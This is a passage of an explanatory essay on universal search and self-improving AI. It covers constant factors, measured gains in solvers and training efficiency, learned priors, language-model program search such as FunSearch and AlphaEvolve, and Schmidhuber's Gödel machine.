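where z depends on the required confidence and is 1.96 for 95 per cent. With σ = 1.2 points, a margin of 1 point takes 6 runs, and a margin of 0.1 points takes more than 550. Each time the margin halves, the number of runs quadruples. A self-improver that has already made the large improvements and is looking for small ones would therefore need far more computing time to recognise each of them.

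Testing more candidates also makes it more likely that a useless one will pass by luck. If a test wrongly passes one useless candidate in 1,000, about 1,000 of the 2^20 candidates described by 20 bits will pass this way. If the noise follows the normal distribution, reducing the error rate to one in a million takes only about 2.4 times as many runs. Noise therefore makes every check require more computation and makes the guarantee probable rather than certain, but it does not by itself put AI design beyond the reach of universal search.

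The runs have to come out of the same budget as the search. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared the effects of settings and random seeds in continuous control, which includes tasks such as steering simulated robots. The choice of settings mattered much more than the seed across all the settings it tried, but the two mattered about equally among the best quarter. Searching widely is therefore a good way to find strong candidates but a poor way to identify the best one.

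### A proxy score as the verifier

The obvious way to make checks faster is to replace the real goal with a proxy. A defender could define success as a score above 90 per cent on a fixed set of questions, after a short training run of a small model with a fixed seed. This specification is formal, and checking it is exact and fairly quick, so Levin's theorem applies unchanged. Researchers already do something similar. *SERA* recommends small experiments that need little compute, on the grounds that performance has tended to follow predictable curves as scale increases.

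But the guarantee now applies to the proxy. Suppose the test consists of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A table of the right answers takes 1,000 bits, and a short program can read it out. Levin search runs every program, including this one, so keeping the answers secret does not stop it from finding the table. If every program that can really work out the answers is much longer than 1,000 bits, the search will almost certainly stop at the table or some other shortcut. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* describes a related failure in learned systems. With unlimited size and computing power, a model with access to a reward signal can become a "savant" that finds solutions by brute force and learns nothing it could use elsewhere. Using new questions for every test would make the table useless, but it would also make the verifier noisy again.

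Small experiments can also mislead even when no shortcut is involved. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods for adjusting language models after their initial training and found that their ranking changed with the size of the model. A search that tests only small models could settle on a method that performs worse than the alternatives at the size people care about. *SERA* warns that its own improvements may not carry over to other families of models.

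Recursive self-improvement makes choosing a proxy even harder, because Levin's theorem is about a property that stays the same throughout the search. Once a system passes the test, the test can no longer distinguish better successors from worse ones, so someone has to design a harder test. Neither Levin search nor M has a verifier for whether the harder test still measures what people want.

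## What measured progress in algorithms says about constant factors

The theorems clearly apply to ordinary algorithms, though not to most of AI design, and researchers have measured how much faster those algorithms have become. Some of the gains changed how running time grows with problem size, and others changed only the constant factor. These measurements therefore test the weakest premise in the constant-factor argument, that constant-factor gains are unimportant.

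### Better growth rates that lose in practice

Strassen's method for multiplying matrices takes c·n^2.81 steps, compared with about 2n³ for the ordinary one, but by Hutter's 2002 account the constant c made it slower at every practical size. The constant does not have to be enormous for this to happen. Strassen's method is faster only when

c · n^2.81 < 2n³, which means n > (c/2)^(1/0.19), or about (c/2)^5.3.

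Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations with the standard method and about cn^2.81 with Strassen's algorithm, where c is a constant. If c were 4, Strassen's algorithm would be faster from n = 39 onwards. If c were 20, it would be faster only from about n = 180,000, when each matrix has more than 30 billion entries. At n = 10,000, the better exponent reduces the number of operations by less than a factor of six, so a c of 12 is enough to cancel the gain. Methods with still better exponents are even less practical. Sherry and Thompson wrote in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever implemented the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 or its successors, because their constants are so large.

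Linear programming is a similar case. The task is to choose values for a set of variables that minimize a quantity, such as a factory's production cost, under linear constraints. The ellipsoid method is guaranteed to finish in polynomial time, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no implementation has performed satisfactorily, despite serious attempts. Software developers got excellent results from the dual simplex method, which has no such guarantee. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis, who said that for every polynomial-time algorithm there was an exponential one he would rather run.

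### Growth rates in 113 families of algorithms

People remember these cases because they are odd, so they may not be typical. Sherry and Thompson reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 families of algorithms, each a group of algorithms that give exact solutions to the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the input size n. They measured the gain by dividing the old algorithm's number of steps at size n by the new one's, leaving out constant factors.

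One family of algorithms finds the stretch of a list of numbers that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took on the order of n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years researchers had reduced this to n² and then n log n, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane found a method that takes on the order of n steps. The gain from first method to last is a factor of a million for a list of 1,000 numbers, and a trillion for a list of a million.

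Few families improved this much. Just under half showed little or no improvement. At the other extreme, 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, typically because someone replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one. The median depends heavily on the size of the problem:

| Problem size n | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
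| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Hutter asked whether the search for asymptotically fast programs typically produces programs that are slow at practical sizes. Sherry and Thompson's data suggest that it usually does not. They reconstructed step counts, including constants, for the first and last algorithms in 65 per cent of the families, and the gains were nearly the same as without the constants. Matrix multiplication is an exception in their sample. They add that complicated algorithms may have larger constants and steps that are harder to count, so constants may matter more in the families they could not check.

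A better growth rate is therefore usually a real gain. But Sherry and Thompson's data don't show that constant-factor gains are unimportant, because they excluded those gains by design. They don't count a program as an improvement if it does the same work in half the steps or spreads it over several processors. They also don't count a switch from one exponential method to another. A family with no recorded progress could still have programs that run a thousand times faster than its first ones.

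### Solvers for linear programs

Commercial software for linear programming supplies much of the missing evidence, because companies have sold successive versions since the 1980s and researchers can run old and new versions on the same computer. Slides from Gurobi (2017), a solver vendor, report solution times for one production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The 1997 version of the CPLEX solver took 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds. The 1997 version was already 480 times faster than the earliest one, which implies that the earliest took about 30 days. The total speedup from the earliest version to the 2003 version was a factor of about 43,500.

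*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) quotes Robert Bixby's estimate that between 1987 and 2001, machines became about a thousand times faster and better algorithms sped up solving by about another thousand times. With both gains, a model that might once have taken a year could be solved in under 30 seconds.

Koch and colleagues measured the progress of the next two decades themselves, comparing the best result from several solvers of around 2001 with the best from several solvers of 2020. To separate the effect of hardware, they also ran unchanged solver code on an 870 MHz processor from the earlier period and on a modern one. Hardware had become about 20 times faster and the algorithms about 9 times faster, for a combined factor of about 180.

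The ninefold gain is the clearest example of progress without a better growth rate in theory. Koch and colleagues call theoretical progress in linear programming over these years "quite limited". Developers took better advantage of the zeros that make up most of a typical model, wrote faster routines for the basic arithmetic, and simplified models more thoroughly before solving them. Given enough time, the old solvers could still handle all but a few of today's linear programs. Universal search could also solve them eventually, but it would take much longer.

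The earlier gains are harder to classify. Solvers of that period also added barrier methods, which can have a polynomial bound on running time, unlike the simplex method. Some of the measured gains also grew with the size of the model. Between 1997 and 2001 the average speedup over 677 models was 2.3, but for models with more than 500,000 rows it was over 20. A constant-factor speedup would be the same at every size. Evidently an improvement can change how running time grows on the models people actually solve, even if nobody has proved a better worst-case bound.

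### Problems that are still exponential

In mixed-integer programming, some variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Solvers split the problem into cases and use techniques such as cutting planes to avoid examining most of them. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that rules out fractional solutions without ruling out any whole-number ones. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* describes an almost tenfold speedup from one version of a solver to the next after its developers added cutting planes, including a type theorists had known about for decades.

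Koch and colleagues found an average algorithmic speedup of about 50 for these problems between 2001 and 2020, but the speedup varied enormously from problem to problem. On one problem, the old solver examined 28,354 cases in 32 hours on the old computer, while the new solver needed one case and 2.67 seconds on the new one. The total speedup was a factor of about 43,700, and hardware explains a factor of perhaps 20. The average excludes another 149 benchmark problems because none of the old solvers could finish them within 24 hours.

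Studies that start earlier report much larger totals. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) shows solvers doubling in speed every 13 months for 21 years on a set of 1,892 problems with the hardware held fixed, a total speedup of about 700,000 times. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate of 780,000 times from 1991 to 2015. These totals depend heavily on the choice of problems and time limits. Koch and colleagues warn that a researcher can produce any speedup by adding problems that the old solvers cannot finish and raising the time limit. Even their more cautious figure of 50 times would count as no improvement in Sherry and Thompson's data, because the worst-case running time remains exponential.

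Results for satisfiability (SAT) solvers are similar. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) compares new solvers on 20-year-old computers with 20-year-old solvers on new computers, and finds that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimates that gains from algorithms in six areas were 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware.

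A processor that is 20 times faster divides the running time by 20, whatever the size of the problem, so faster hardware is also a constant-factor gain. Anyone who dismisses a ninefold gain from software because it is only a constant factor would have to dismiss two decades of faster computers as well.

### How fast AI training has become more efficient

Algorithmic progress in AI training is usually measured by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a roughly threefold reduction per year, or a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

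Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central estimate of six. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, for each model. They then assumed that

C = k · log F + b,

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is the value of extra computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

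The estimate depends heavily on k. If extra computation seems to add little, the formula gives a higher rate of algorithmic progress. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a factor of 4 a year, the LLaMA 3.1 models alone give 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues used the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9. A separate estimate of 16 to 60 a year overlaps with the upper part of their range. The figures of 3 and 6 are therefore compatible, but the rate is uncertain by a factor of several.

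Part of the disagreement may come from the formula's assumption that a better algorithm saves the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this assumption. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggest it is wrong.

Researchers trained small language models, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and removed recent improvements to measure how much each one saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM, a type of network that was standard before 2017, but the measured saving was only 7.9-fold.

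The gain from switching from the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind current language models, grew with scale by contrast. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their estimate for 2023 based on the growth trend of notable models, and got a factor of 352. They attributed a further factor of 3.7 to a better way of dividing computation between model size and amount of data, which also matters more at large scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold total gain they estimated.

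Most of the 352 comes from extrapolating from tiny models, and a small error in the slope would change the figure a lot. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier study's 22,000. Still, the gap between the two designs widened within the experiments, before any extrapolation.

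### Why a growing gain is still a constant to universal search

Suppose an LSTM needs C operations to reach a target and a Transformer needs f(C) times fewer. If f(C) were the same for every C, the Transformer would be a constant-factor improvement. If f(C) keeps growing, as these experiments suggest, the gain eventually exceeds any constant.

The Transformer's advantage over universal search, however, is only a constant factor. Levin search applies if a test can detect when a model has reached the target. The Transformer's training recipe is a fixed program of l bits, so Levin search reaches the target in at most 2^l times the recipe's own training and testing time, a factor that doesn't change with scale. The LSTM has no such guarantee, so in theory it is a worse choice than Levin search.

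The theoretical ranking is useless in practice. If the recipe had 1,000 bits, the LSTM would fall behind Levin search's bound only when f(C) exceeded 2^1000, or about 10^301. The Transformer needs at least one operation, so f(C) cannot be larger than C. The LSTM would first have to use more than 10^301 operations, whereas Lloyd estimates that the universe has performed about 10^120.

The same reasoning covers Kadane's method, the barrier methods and every other algorithm with a known program and answers that can be checked quickly. Universal search is within a constant factor of all of them, whether or not they improved on the previous method's growth rate. Gains within that constant can be important, since they include the trillionfold gain from Kadane's method on a list of a million numbers.

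### An AI system that speeds up training code

People made most of these improvements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which the company's own AI models do similar work. Each new model is given code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code by an average factor of about 3 in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a factor of 4.

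A 52-fold speedup would cut a week of computing to a little over three hours. It is probably a constant factor, since the task is to run a given training job faster, but Anthropic does not report how the speedup changes with the size of the job. Either way, AI improved AI code by the kind of gain dismissed in the constant-factor argument.

The result is self-reported, and Anthropic warns against reading too much into the number. The size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The result does not mean that real training runs have become 52 times faster, because engineers have usually optimised the code for large runs already. Anthropic considers comparisons between models, and with a human on the same task, more informative than the number. People also chose the goal and wrote the checks, and the faster code trained a small test model, not the next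 version of Claude. The test therefore does not show a system improving its own successor, or whether AI research as a whole is accelerating.

### How much room is left

A speedup measures how much faster a program is than the original, but not how close it is to the fastest possible version. If the fastest possible version of Anthropic's training code is 60 times faster than the original, the models optimizing it have little left to gain, but if it is a million times faster, they still have most of the improvement to find.

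Theory can sometimes show that an algorithm's growth rate cannot be improved. Any program that finds the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list has to read all n numbers, so no method can have a better growth rate than Kadane's algorithm, and only the constant factor is left to improve. For many other problems, nobody knows the best possible growth rate. Sherry and Thompson found that new algorithm families and improvements to old ones both became rarer after the 1970s, but they could not tell whether researchers had reached the theoretical optimum, used up the easy ideas, or moved on to approximate methods.

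Past rates of progress are a poor substitute for a known limit. According to Gurobi's 2017 slides, linear-programming algorithms had made little progress since 2004, so anyone who extrapolated from the 43,500-fold gain up to 2003 would have expected too much of the following decade. Extrapolating from the slower period in 2017 may have led to expecting too little. As late as 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors, which are poorly suited to calculations with so many zeros. *cuPDLPx* (2025) reports high performance on these processors with a different type of algorithm.

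Measured efficiency can keep rising after researchers stop finding better methods. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same refinement, a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year, because each model uses more computation than the last and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. But they are always twice as efficient as a Transformer without the refinement, so their yearly progress against that baseline is zero.

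## Prior knowledge and learned search biases

The engineers who sped up linear-programming solvers knew the mathematics and the old code, so they tested only a tiny fraction of the possible changes. Levin search starts without such knowledge, and its constant factor measures how much time it loses as a result.

### What a bit is worth

In ordinary Levin search, a program's share of the time depends only on its length. But the weights can follow any prior over programs, as long as they add up to at most 1. If program p has weight P(p) and needs t_p steps, including checking, the search has an answer within

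t_p / P(p)

steps. Ordinary Levin search is the case where P(p) = 2^-l(p). For other priors, log₂(1/P(p)) acts as the program's effective length. Doubling a program's weight makes its effective length one bit shorter and halves the bound.

Suppose a 60-bit program takes a million steps on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. The bound on search time is about 1.2 × 10^24 steps, or 37 million years. Suppose also that 50 of the 60 bits are a subroutine that appeared in many earlier solutions. If the language gets a new instruction with a 10-bit code that calls this subroutine, the program's effective length falls to 20 bits, and the bound falls to about 10^12 steps, or under 18 minutes. Learning has reduced the bound by a factor of 2^40, although the program itself runs no faster.

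*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* compares this to naming a theorem. Once a common sequence of proof steps has a name, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, mathematicians can state it briefly and are more likely to try it.

### Bias-optimality

Schmidhuber defines a standard for how well a search uses its prior. A searcher is n-bias-optimal if, for any total search time T, it solves every problem r that has a solution p with

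t(p, r) ≤ P(p | r) · T / n.

Here t(p, r) is the time needed to create p and test it on r, and P(p | r) is the prior weight of p for this problem. If n = 1, the searcher is bias-optimal. With a million steps, for example, it must succeed if some solution has a weight of 1/1,000 and takes at most 1,000 steps to create and test. Levin search in rounds is 4-bias-optimal, because the last round it completes has a time limit of at least about a quarter of the total time.

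Unlike asymptotic optimality, this standard does not allow a huge hidden constant, but it takes the prior as given. Two bias-optimal searchers can differ by a factor of 2^40 on the same problem, as in the example above, because one has a better prior. A system whose search is already bias-optimal can therefore improve greatly by changing the weights in its prior.

### The programming language as a prior

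A programming language determines how long each program is, so it also determines the weights. If sorting is a built-in 8-bit instruction in one language and takes 200 bits to write in another, the share of Levin search's time that goes to a sorting program is about 6 × 10^57 times larger in the first language. The language in Schmidhuber's experiments had instructions for recursion, loops and arithmetic, and some that were specific to the tasks.

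Changing the reference machine alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, so the choice of language seems harmless for Levin search too. If a c-bit program can translate language B into language A, Levin search in A is at most 2^c times slower than in B on every problem, ignoring translation time.

The theorem is more useful for prediction than for search. Schmidhuber describes a universal predictor that assigns any data at least a constant multiple of the probability that a rival predictor assigns it. If that constant is 2^-1000, the universal predictor's total extra loss on a logarithmic scale is at most 1,000 bits, regardless of the amount of data. This equals the loss from predicting 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. In Levin search, however, a 1,000-bit translator can multiply the time needed to solve a single problem by about 10^301.

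*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* proves a similar result for any two universal solvers but says the constant is too large in practice. A translator for a useful programming language would rarely fit in 1,000 bits. Even a short translator can matter, as a 10-bit change of reference machine did for AIXI.

### Who gains and who loses

Since the weights add up to at most 1, at most 2^20 programs, or about a million, can have an effective length of 20 bits or less. There are up to 2^60 programs of 60 bits, so at most one in 2^40 of them can get the improvement in the example. Choosing the right ones requires information about which problems will come up.

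A designer can limit the slowdown for the other programs by giving half the total weight to the old prior and half to the new one. Finding any program then takes at most twice as long as before, a penalty of one bit, while the favoured programs are still about 500 billion times faster to find. Learning a bias therefore risks little, but it helps only if past experience is relevant to future problems.

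*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* expresses the gain as

log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h | D),

where ℓ(h) is the effective length of the solution h before learning and ℓ(h | D) is its effective length after learning from data D. The paper calls the difference the information that the data and the solution share. This equation is true by definition, but the paper also derives a limit on the gain. If past and future tasks come independently from the same process q, the shared information can be no greater than about K(q), the length of the shortest program for that process. If q has a 100-bit description, no amount of experience can speed up the search by more than about 2^100. If the tasks come from the universal prior itself, which takes only a few lines to define, there is practically nothing to learn.

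This limit assumes that the searcher starts from an ideal prior based on Kolmogorov complexity, which no computer can calculate. A searcher with a worse prior can gain more. The limit may also be very high in the real world. The paper cites evidence that the information shared by two stretches of text, each n tokens (words or parts of words) long, grows roughly as n^0.8. Doubling both stretches would increase the shared information by about 74 per cent. Nobody knows whether this pattern continues indefinitely.

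### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, apply when a searcher has no useful information about its problems. The searcher explores a finite set of points and learns a point's score only by testing it. If every possible assignment of scores to points is equally likely, all methods that never test the same point twice do equally well on average after any given number of tests.

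In Sunehag's simple example of searching for a hidden string, every order of testing is equally good on average if all strings are equally likely. A failed test rules out one string but gives no information about the rest, so a learner cannot use it to choose a better order for the remaining tests.

The theorems confirm that no prior is best for every set of problems, but they average over functions that are almost all patternless. A function that gives a yes or no for each 20-bit string is a table of 1,048,576 bits, and fewer than one in 2^1,000,000 of these tables can be described in 20,000 bits or less. The problems people can write down all belong to this tiny minority, so average performance over all functions is a poor guide to performance on them. The theorems also count tests, not computing time, and assume that the searcher cannot look inside the verifier, whereas a solver for logical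 formulas can read the formula and use its structure.

Yampolskiy argues that the no-free-lunch theorems make a universal search over possible minds computationally impossible, because we have no information that would reduce the search space. A blind search for a long program is hopeless, but that follows from the factor 2^l(p) without these theorems. We also have information that reduces the search space, since people know a good deal about which AI designs have worked.

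### Learning from solved problems

Solomonoff proposed in the 1980s that a search should learn from the problems it has already solved. According to *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, he observed that experience allows shorter codes for useful programs, for instance by reusing parts of earlier solutions. The next search then starts with better weights.

Schmidhuber and colleagues tried a related method in the 1990s called Adaptive Levin Search. Each time a program solves a problem, the method raises that program's weight and lowers the others. For example, a rule might multiply every weight by 0.9 after each success and give the remaining tenth to the successful program. If that program had a weight of 2^-30 and also solves the next problem, the bound on search time falls from about a billion times the program's running time to ten times. But if a program solves none of 100 problems in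 a row, its bound becomes about 38,000 times higher. If it is then the program that solves problem 101, the search would have done better without changing the weights. Schmidhuber calls this overfitting. He also objects that the rule for changing the weights is fixed, so the method cannot learn a better one.

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver permanently stores every solution for later programs to reuse or edit. It spends half its time on programs that extend the latest success and half on fresh ones. In his experiments, it reused earlier solutions to find a program that changed the search weights and made the search 1,000 times faster, about the same speedup as shortening the target program by 10 bits.

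### Language models as priors over programs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and therefore to every program. It learns these probabilities from enormous amounts of text and code, most of it written by people.

A program of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has an effective length of about 4,980 bits if every token is equally likely. If a language model gives each correct token a probability of 95 per cent, the effective length falls to about 22 bits, and the exact program turns up about once in five million samples. Usually many other programs would work equally well, so the first success should come sooner.

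The information can come from training, a prompt, or documents that the model looks up. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* treats all of these alike, so ten useful bits in a prompt can shorten the search about 1,000-fold.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, an early system of this kind. A language model wrote new versions of a function, an evaluator ran and scored them, and the best versions went into later prompts. The model's weights never changed. The best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before.

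The researchers put the brute-force search space for this problem at around 3^1,600 possibilities, or about 2,500 bits. FunSearch needed on the order of a million samples, or about 20 bits. The model accounts for only part of the difference. People supplied a program skeleton that built the set one vector at a time, so the model only had to write the function that chose the next vector to try. Later samples also built on earlier ones.

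### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a more capable successor from Google DeepMind. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It takes a parent program and some other earlier programs from a database.
2. It builds a prompt from them, with their scores and any background the user provides.
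3. Google's Gemini models propose a change to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The program and its score go into the database.

AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code and needs thousands of samples, whereas FunSearch changed at most 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples. A thousandfold reduction in samples corresponds to about 10 bits, though AlphaEvolve also had richer prompts and more computing power for each test.

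AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method takes when applied twice. When the new method is applied recursively to n × n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as about n^2.792, instead of n^2.807 with Strassen's. For matrices with a million rows, Strassen's method needs only about 1.2 times as many multiplications as the new one. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

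AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the models it runs on. Gemini's training relies on a routine that splits large matrix multiplications into blocks, and the best block sizes depend on the hardware and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing them that made the routine 23 per cent faster on average than it was with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Finding the rule took days instead of months. AlphaEvolve also made one configuration of another routine, FlashAttention, 32 per cent faster, and found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

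The training result shows Gemini helping to reduce the time needed to train Gemini. The gain was small, since halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent. The figures come from Google itself.

A good prior matters most when each test is slow, because it reduces the number of candidates to test. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to rewrite an optimisation program in search of a better limit on the growth rate of matrix multiplication. The program takes about five hours to run on one graphics processor, and a separate program then checked the result with exact arithmetic. At that speed, testing a million candidates on one processor would take about 570 years, while testing a thousand would take about seven months.

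### How much of the gain comes from the model

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time. On the matrix problem, results got worse when they used only a small language model, left out the background information, or gave the model the same starting program every time instead of its latest successes. Both the prior and the search therefore contributed. But every test kept a language model, so the tests cannot show how much the same search would achieve with random changes to the code.

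In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) took the opposite approach and removed most of the search. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems. All three used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. One method sampled many independent programs from the model and kept the best, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other added some earlier working programs, chosen at random regardless of score, to its prompts, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

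This is good evidence that the model accounts for much of the performance, though ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each problem, and it doesn't show that search is unimportant. One of the nine problems asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, while the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, but AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. *CodeEvolve* (2025) also reports beating two other systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems under matched conditions, which suggests that the details of the search can matter.

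Results also vary with the model when the search method stays the same. *SEDIMA* (2026) reports speed-ups for five language models on a set of programming tasks, all using one search method. The speed-ups ranged from 2.6-fold to 14.9-fold on a problem about where to build facilities, and from 21-fold to 68-fold on a graph-comparison task. No model achieved any speed-up on one simple geometric task.

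People also supply some of the information. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve expert hints about packing circles, it found the best known arrangement in all three runs, compared with one of three without the hints. On another problem, AlphaEvolve and the systems in the comparison had all lowered a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to cover more functions and be easier to optimise, all three methods in their comparison reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

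Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four evolutionary coding agents in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*. The most common change adjusted a number in the program, but structural and efficiency changes were more likely to help. About 30 per cent of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run. Solomonoff's updating could in principle reduce this repetition by changing the search's weights during the run, based on the search's own history.

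### A language model inside universal search

A defender of universal search can extend the inclusion argument to language models, since a trained model is also a program. This proves that problems with a fast verifier can eventually be solved without a learned prior, and that any fixed model is faster than Levin search on them by at most a constant factor.

The size of the constant depends on where the model's knowledge comes from. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters is a program of about 16 billion bits before compression. Levin search could take 2^16,000,000,000 times as long as running that model directly, a factor far larger than the roughly 2^400 operations possible in the universe so far.

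Counting only the training program gives a much shorter length, but that program produces nothing useful without data. If Levin search starts with no data, the program it finds has to include the data, and every bit that compression cannot remove doubles the bound. A short program could instead simulate a world to produce similar data, but this could take far too long, as with the evolved self-improver.

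The other option is to give the data to Levin search as input. The search can then run the training program on it and use the resulting model, so its time is at most

2^l(training program) · (training time + time⁺_model(x)).

Once Levin search is given the training data, the data no longer adds to the exponent, but a training program of only 10,000 bits (1,250 characters) still gives a factor of about 10^3,010. The search also now has the same body of human knowledge as the language model, so its guarantee is no longer evidence that prior knowledge is unnecessary. If the model's developers later add new data, Levin search must receive it too, or the limit on the model's possible lead rises.

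## The Gödel machine, a self-improver aimed at the constants

Learned weights can make a search trillions of times faster, but Adaptive Levin Search uses a fixed rule to change them. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It can start with an asymptotically optimal search and then try to reduce the constants that asymptotic optimality ignores.

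### How the machine works

A Gödel machine runs on a computer with a single life of T steps. A utility function, u, defines its goal. In the standard example, u is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)].

Every step of computation uses up part of that life, so u takes constant factors into account. The initial software has three parts:

- **The initial problem solver** interacts with the environment and earns rewards. It can be any existing method, even a poor one.
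- **The axioms** describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what actions cost, what the designer knows about the environment, the rules of probability, and u. They also describe the initial software itself. This is not circular, since a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
- **The proof searcher** runs alongside the problem solver and looks for useful rewrites.

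The proof searcher applies Levin search to "proof techniques", which are programs that write proofs. This is often faster than listing proofs in order of length, as Hutter's M does, because a short program can write a long proof. A proof technique can add an axiom to its proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or add a fact it has just read from the machine's memory, such as a recent observation. It can also write switchprog, a candidate replacement for some or all of the machine's software.

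The search succeeds when a proof ends in the target theorem:

u(run switchprog at time t₁) > u(keep the current program at time t₁).

A checking routine then makes sure that t₁ has not already passed, and runs switchprog at that moment.

Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine with a life of 100 years that spends the first 10 building faster hardware. If it gets no reward during that time, and its yearly reward afterwards is proportional to its speed, a speed-up of 12 per cent is enough to justify the investment, because 90 × 1.12 is just over 100. In the theorems about Levin search and M, a gain of 12 per cent would be absorbed by the constants.

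### Switching now or waiting

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem addresses the concern that a machine might miss a better rewrite by accepting the first one it can justify. If u is formally defined, the axioms are consistent, and the machine has proved the target theorem for a rewrite, then executing that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative.

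The proof is short. If the machine keeps its current program, the proof searcher also keeps running, and the machine will execute any better rewrite it finds later. The value of keeping the current program therefore includes the value of those later rewrites.

For example, suppose that a machine has 10 hours left and does one unit of work an hour. Rewrite A would double its speed but delete the proof searcher. If the machine waits, it will find rewrite B after an hour, and B would raise its speed to 100 units an hour. The machine would do 20 units of work with A and 1 + 9 × 100 = 901 by waiting, so the target theorem for A is false. If A also kept the proof searcher and doubled its speed, the machine would find B after half an hour and do 1 + 9.5 × 100 = 951 units, so this version of A would be worth adopting at once.

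The theorem calls a rewrite "globally optimal" only in comparison with what this particular proof searcher would find if the machine waited. Waiting is worth less if the searcher is poor, so the machine may then accept a mediocre rewrite. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will reach the best possible program, or that it will ever rewrite itself. The comparison also depends on u, even if u does not describe what the designer wanted.

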